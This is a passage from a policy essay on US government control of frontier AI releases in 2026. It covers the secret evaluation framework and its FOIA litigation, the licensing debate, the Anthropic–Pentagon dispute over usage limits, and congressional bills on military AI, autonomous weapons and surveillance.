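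Accounts differ slightly on who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared their names with the government. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that the White House approved them. The article, which draws on Politico, also reports that OpenAI consulted two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

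OpenAI complied but objected publicly, saying it did not believe such a process should become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It described the limited launch as a short-term step while it and the administration worked out a repeatable process under the executive order. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

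The government does not seem to have used a legal order to get this delay of about 12 days. The executive order's framework did not yet exist, and no export-control letter to OpenAI has become public. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it shared the government's worries about hacking, or because it wanted good relations with a large customer. It also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

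### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework on time but decided to show it only to participating companies. White House staff went over it with some of them on August 4, and uninvited companies did not learn what it contained (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of participants and the legal authority for it. It sued on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, as Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to a few categories of records.

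On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, citing national security, confidential business information and legal privilege, among other grounds. It did so despite an agreement reached with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of records that the government had to supply. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government pointed to a May 24 draft of the executive order for the framework's legal authority, but withheld that draft too. A voluntary program may not need much legal authority, but the public still cannot see what authority the government thinks it has.

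The other 28 records are messages, almost all of them emails, telling AI developers which trusted partners were, in Bot Mutiny's words, "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. They are dated from June 25 to September 17, so the government began clearing early users the day before OpenAI's limited launch and more than a month before it finished the framework. The government told Protect Democracy that it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers proposed names and officials chose among them.

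National security is probably the government's best argument for secrecy. The framework might disclose which hacking abilities make a model "covered", and a hostile developer or spy could use that information. This would justify removing the threshold and test details from the published version. It is a weaker reason to withhold the timetable, the developers' duties or the procedure for resolving disputes. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims as of November 6.

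### Does this amount to licensing?

The government has used or planned four ways to see a model early or restrict its release, and they differ considerably in legal force.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Access for testing before and after release | Voluntary; no known power to delay a model |
| The framework under the June order | Up to 30 days' access to models with strong hacking abilities, and a part in choosing early users | Voluntary under the order; the framework's own text is secret |
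| The letter of June 12 | Control over foreign nationals' access to two models | Binding, with criminal and civil penalties; withdrawn on June 30 |
| The request about GPT-5.6 | A limited launch on June 26, with a broad launch only after approval in July | No known legal order |

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. He makes his case more fully in the Center for American Progress article, where he accepts that no single step creates a license. But he argues that the president now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when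 the public may use them, which makes the framework voluntary "in name only".

The administration rejects this description. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasizes that the order forbids mandatory licensing and that the government should work with innovators, "not stifle them". It also says the administration is not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

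On a strict definition of licensing, the administration is right. Under a licensing system, a company breaks the law if it releases a product without permission. No US law prohibits releasing a frontier model that the government has not reviewed, and the order sets no penalty for a developer that refuses to join the framework.

Conner's argument is about what would happen next. Commerce has shown it can respond to a model it considers dangerous with a letter that takes effect immediately, and a developer that relies on foreign customers and engineers cannot easily ignore such a letter. The anonymous official's defense of the June 12 letter supports Conner, because if export controls are the last resort when a company will not "work with us", cooperation is not entirely voluntary.

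The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court before the June 12 letter, and some observers suspected that Commerce was singling the company out. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concluded from the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that the government probably had a broader policy on powerful models, since it was also restraining a company it was on good terms with. The two companies were still treated differently, as OpenAI got a request before its launch and Anthropic got a binding order after its own.

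The evidence for a general system is thin. The government is publicly known to have restricted releases by two companies, both in June, and it allowed both to release broadly within three weeks. The index shows that officials kept clearing early users through September, which gave them real control over who got a powerful new tool first. It does not show that they delayed or refused any public launch after July. Nobody outside the process knows whether a developer has ignored the government's wishes since then, or what happened if one did.

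Export controls would also be incomplete as a licensing system. They generally do not apply to information freely available to the public, so the government could do little about a model whose weights were already public. A letter from Commerce restricts access by foreigners, and it affects Americans only when a company cannot tell which of its users are foreign. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans even if Commerce objected to the model.

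Conner worries most about abuse. He imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, or that delays one company's model to help a competitor the president's family has invested in. He offers no evidence that either has happened. But the secrecy would make both hard to detect, and a federal judge found in August that this administration had punished Anthropic for its speech.

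A formal license might protect developers better than the present arrangement does. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a government that requires a license for speech must decide promptly and carry the burden of proof in court. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. In the closest precedent, a Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that licensing the export of encryption source code was unconstitutional, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. A developer that delays a launch at officials' request has no formal refusal to appeal, and the June 2 order gives it no rights it could enforce in court.

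## Who should set the limits on use: the supplier, the agency or Congress?

Anthropic holds that a supplier may decide what it is willing to sell, and that a customer who wants something else can buy it elsewhere. The Pentagon holds that officials answerable to voters should control every lawful use of the technology in its systems. Several members of Congress want to write the limits into law, which would bind every supplier and every administration. They introduced at least six bills on military AI in 2026, and the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included ideas from some of them. None had become law by December 5.

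### Letting suppliers choose their terms

Procurement rules have long directed agencies to buy commercial software under its usual license if that license meets their needs and complies with federal law. Four trade associations relied on this tradition when they supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they argued that the Pentagon had treated a disagreement about commercial terms as a supply-chain risk. They wrote that if agencies can do this, technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the danger.

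FIRE (2026), a free speech organization, also argued in a California brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and other groups that people at Anthropic shaped how Claude responds, so the government was asking the company to change its own expression. This objection fits an order to retrain Claude better than it fits the Pentagon's actual demand, which concerned only contract terms.

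The law professor Alan Rozenshtein reached a similar practical conclusion without relying on the free-speech argument, which he expected to fail. In *The Right Remedy in the Anthropic Case* (2026), he wrote that the government may stop buying from Anthropic whenever it likes, as long as it uses ordinary procurement channels. He accepted that a developer keeps influence over a customer because it can update its models, but noted that the same is true of most software hosted by an outside vendor.

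However, a supplier's limits cover only its own product. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from companies that had agreed to all lawful uses, so Anthropic kept itself out of the disputed uses but did not prevent them. A company can also drop a limit when its leaders or investors change their minds, and the public has no vote on the decision.

### Leaving lawful use to accountable officials

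The America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline to do business with it. But Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the institute, wrote in August that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". O'Neill (2026) went further in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, arguing that once a company is closely involved in national security operations, the government may treat the company's conditions, and any uncertainty about them, as serious supply-chain concerns.

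A supplier can refuse to sell to the military at the start. Later, soldiers' lives may depend on the product, and the people responsible for those lives should decide how to use it. This position is more reasonable than saying that a company must sell to the military. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes Justice Department lawyers at the July hearing in California describing AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque". A customer that cannot fully inspect a product has to trust its maker more, so it has good reason to care about the maker's intentions.

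But the argument fits Anthropic's case poorly. Both bans predated the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, and it was the Pentagon that later asked for new terms. O'Neill wrote instead that Anthropic "later objected" to certain uses after the military had adopted its technology.

Officials are also less accountable for secret work than for public decisions, because voters cannot punish a president for a surveillance program they have never heard of. Congressional committees can learn about some classified programs, which is one reason to give Congress a larger role in setting the limits.

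### Having Congress write the limits

An administration can change Pentagon policy much faster than Congress can change a law. On June 5, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

Congress had so far mostly asked the Pentagon to report on the directive. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the think tank LawAI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), traces this through three annual defense acts. The fiscal 2024 act required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The fiscal 2025 act required yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approved or deployed, and the fiscal 2026 act required notice within 30 days of any waiver.

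They suggest that Congress could now turn all or part of the directive into law while letting the Pentagon waive some requirements when necessary. They also propose that strict rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to reconsider them as the technology changes. This would reduce the risk of outdated rules, but the limits would lapse if Congress were deadlocked at the deadline.

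Congress can also be too slow. The fiscal 2026 act gave the Pentagon until January 2028 to finish assessing its major AI systems. Developers release new frontier models many times a year, so the Pentagon could retire some models before it has assessed them.

### The bills of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill came closest to turning Anthropic's two bans into law. According to her office's one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (March 2026), it would bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic mass surveillance and from using lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement.

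On June 2, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would set more detailed limits. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to identify Americans in the United States by matching datasets, track their movements, map their associations, give them risk scores or compile dossiers on them. It would also bar the department from using AI to analyze purchased or leaked data for the "primary purpose of circumventing" legal protections. The bill makes exceptions for cyber defense, people who consent, and specific and credible threats to the department's people, facilities or operations.

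Gillibrand would also ban autonomous weapons, with a list of exceptions. One would let a warship's crew use a supervised autonomous system to shoot down incoming missiles or drones, but it covers only ships and vehicles with people on board. If drones attacked an uncrewed supply ship, the Pentagon could apparently use an autonomous system to jam them but not to shoot them down. Congress could fix that gap, but it might take another year's defense bill.

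Other bills focus on who is responsible for using force. *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, describes one bill meant to preserve human judgment and accountability, and another on the skills service members might lose by relying on AI. According to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, Senator Adam Schiff's bill would make the Pentagon name an accountable commander for every engagement involving AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. That commander would have to keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

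Representative Don Beyer introduced a similar measure in the House, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, on July 16. His cosponsors included a Republican, Tom Barrett of Michigan. Most of the other sponsors were Democrats. This made the annual defense bill important, because it needs votes from both parties in the Senate.

### What the defense bill would do

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set military policy and authorize spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its fiscal 2027 version on June 10. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the committee's Republican majority accepted AI rules based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, along with substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The House committee gave the Pentagon more freedom.

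| Subject | Senate committee's version | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for force | Commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | Pentagon policy must "preserve existing human command responsibility" |
| The autonomous weapons directive | Writes its review process into law and adds testing standards | Tells the Pentagon to update it within a year |
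| Failures | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses | A program to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
| Wider use | Urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI | A framework for deploying new models quickly, in the committee's text |

The Senate version would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike Gillibrand's bill, it would allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

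It would also prohibit using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That phrase comes from the Pentagon's existing directive and does not ban autonomous weapons, despite the headline. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite, explains that a person could satisfy it by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The Senate rules also require supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected targets, but they would still permit some uses that Anthropic's contract ruled out.

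Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* reports a poll in which 75% of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. The advocacy group supports stricter rules, but the poll is weaker evidence of public support for them than it looks, because people could agree whether they want a human to approve every shot or are satisfied if a commander decides where to send the weapon.

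Bloomberg Law reported that the Senate bill would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang considered its surveillance protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. If the ban is as broad as Bloomberg Law's description suggests, the Pentagon might not be able to use AI to watch for intruders at its US bases. The ban's effect would therefore depend heavily on its exceptions.

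None of these limits on use would stop a secretary from designating a supplier over a contract term. Section 812 of *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027*, as reported to the U.S. Senate, is titled "Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk". Section 3252 has the same title, so section 812 probably amends that law, which Hegseth used against Anthropic. Section 831 would create an office to coordinate supply-chain risk management. Neither title mentions disputes over usage policies. To prevent another designation like Anthropic's, Congress could define "adversary" in Section 3252 and "manipulate" in Section 4713, since the courts' different conclusions about intent stem mainly from those two words.

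The defense bill stalled over other issues. On July 14, senators voted 50 to 46 in favor of beginning debate, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House narrowly passed its own version on July 22, and its leaders arranged to attach a voter identification bill that the Senate had been unable to pass (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

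On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a Senate vote on a large package that might include the defense bill. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, for The Epoch Times, that the parties were still negotiating and that the text might come out that weekend. Government funding was due to run out on December 11. A compromise could keep the Senate's AI rules, the House's looser ones or neither.

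### How the positions handle hard cases

If a supplier learns during a military campaign that commanders are using its model in a way it considers wrong, it should not be able to withdraw the model overnight, because troops may depend on it. The case for official control is persuasive here, but someone who favors supplier choice can also accept this restriction. Amodei's February pledge to help the Pentagon change suppliers, which FIRE quotes, included "avoiding disruption to ongoing military planning, operations, or other critical missions".

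That pledge applied if the Pentagon decided to leave, but not if Anthropic decided to withdraw. A contract could cover both by requiring the supplier to keep the model available for six months after either side ends the agreement. Gillibrand's bill would also help, because it requires fallback procedures before the Pentagon uses AI in its riskiest applications. She had technical failures and security breaches in mind, but the procedures would be just as useful if a supplier withdrew.

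The logistics contractor in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's example refuses to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection. The Pentagon can deal with this in advance by identifying a service as essential and requiring the contractor to continue it during a crisis. A contractor that agrees to this and then refuses has broken its contract. But if it made armored vehicles a condition from the start, it is keeping to the contract when it refuses to go without them, and it would be unfair to call it a security threat because the Pentagon later found the condition inconvenient. Congress is also poorly placed to set terms this detailed, such as the number of armored vehicles a convoy needs.

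Contracts work fairly well in that case because the contractor is mainly protecting its own employees. With AI, many of the people at risk are not parties to the contract. An American whose phone records end up in a Pentagon database cannot negotiate with the department or the developer.

The Pentagon might buy location data and use an AI model to study the daily movements of everyone living near its bases, to look for foreign agents. Officials might have a sincere security reason, and their lawyers might conclude that current law allows it. Anthropic could refuse to let them use Claude, but they could turn to a supplier with looser terms. Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from running such a broad search on Americans without a specific and credible threat, whichever model it used.

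Her bill covers only the Pentagon, though, so the FBI could still buy the same data and analyze it with AI if other laws allowed. Congress is the right body to debate this practice in public, but its earlier attempt to restrict data purchases died in the Senate. While Congress does nothing, a supplier's refusal can at least make officials look for another supplier and draw public attention to the practice.

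Supplier choice also depends on how many companies can do the work. If only three companies made good enough models and all three refused the same use, their executives would in effect set national policy. If they agreed among themselves to refuse, they might also break antitrust law. In 2026, however, Anthropic's main competitors accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The June 5 memorandum also directed Hegseth and the intelligence agencies to revise their procurement processes for "rapid onboarding" of leading models from several vendors. If the Pentagon can switch models quickly, one supplier's refusal disrupts an operation less, and the Pentagon has less reason to treat that supplier as a security risk. But the refusal also protects the public less, because another company can provide the same service within days, whereas a statutory limit would apply to every supplier.
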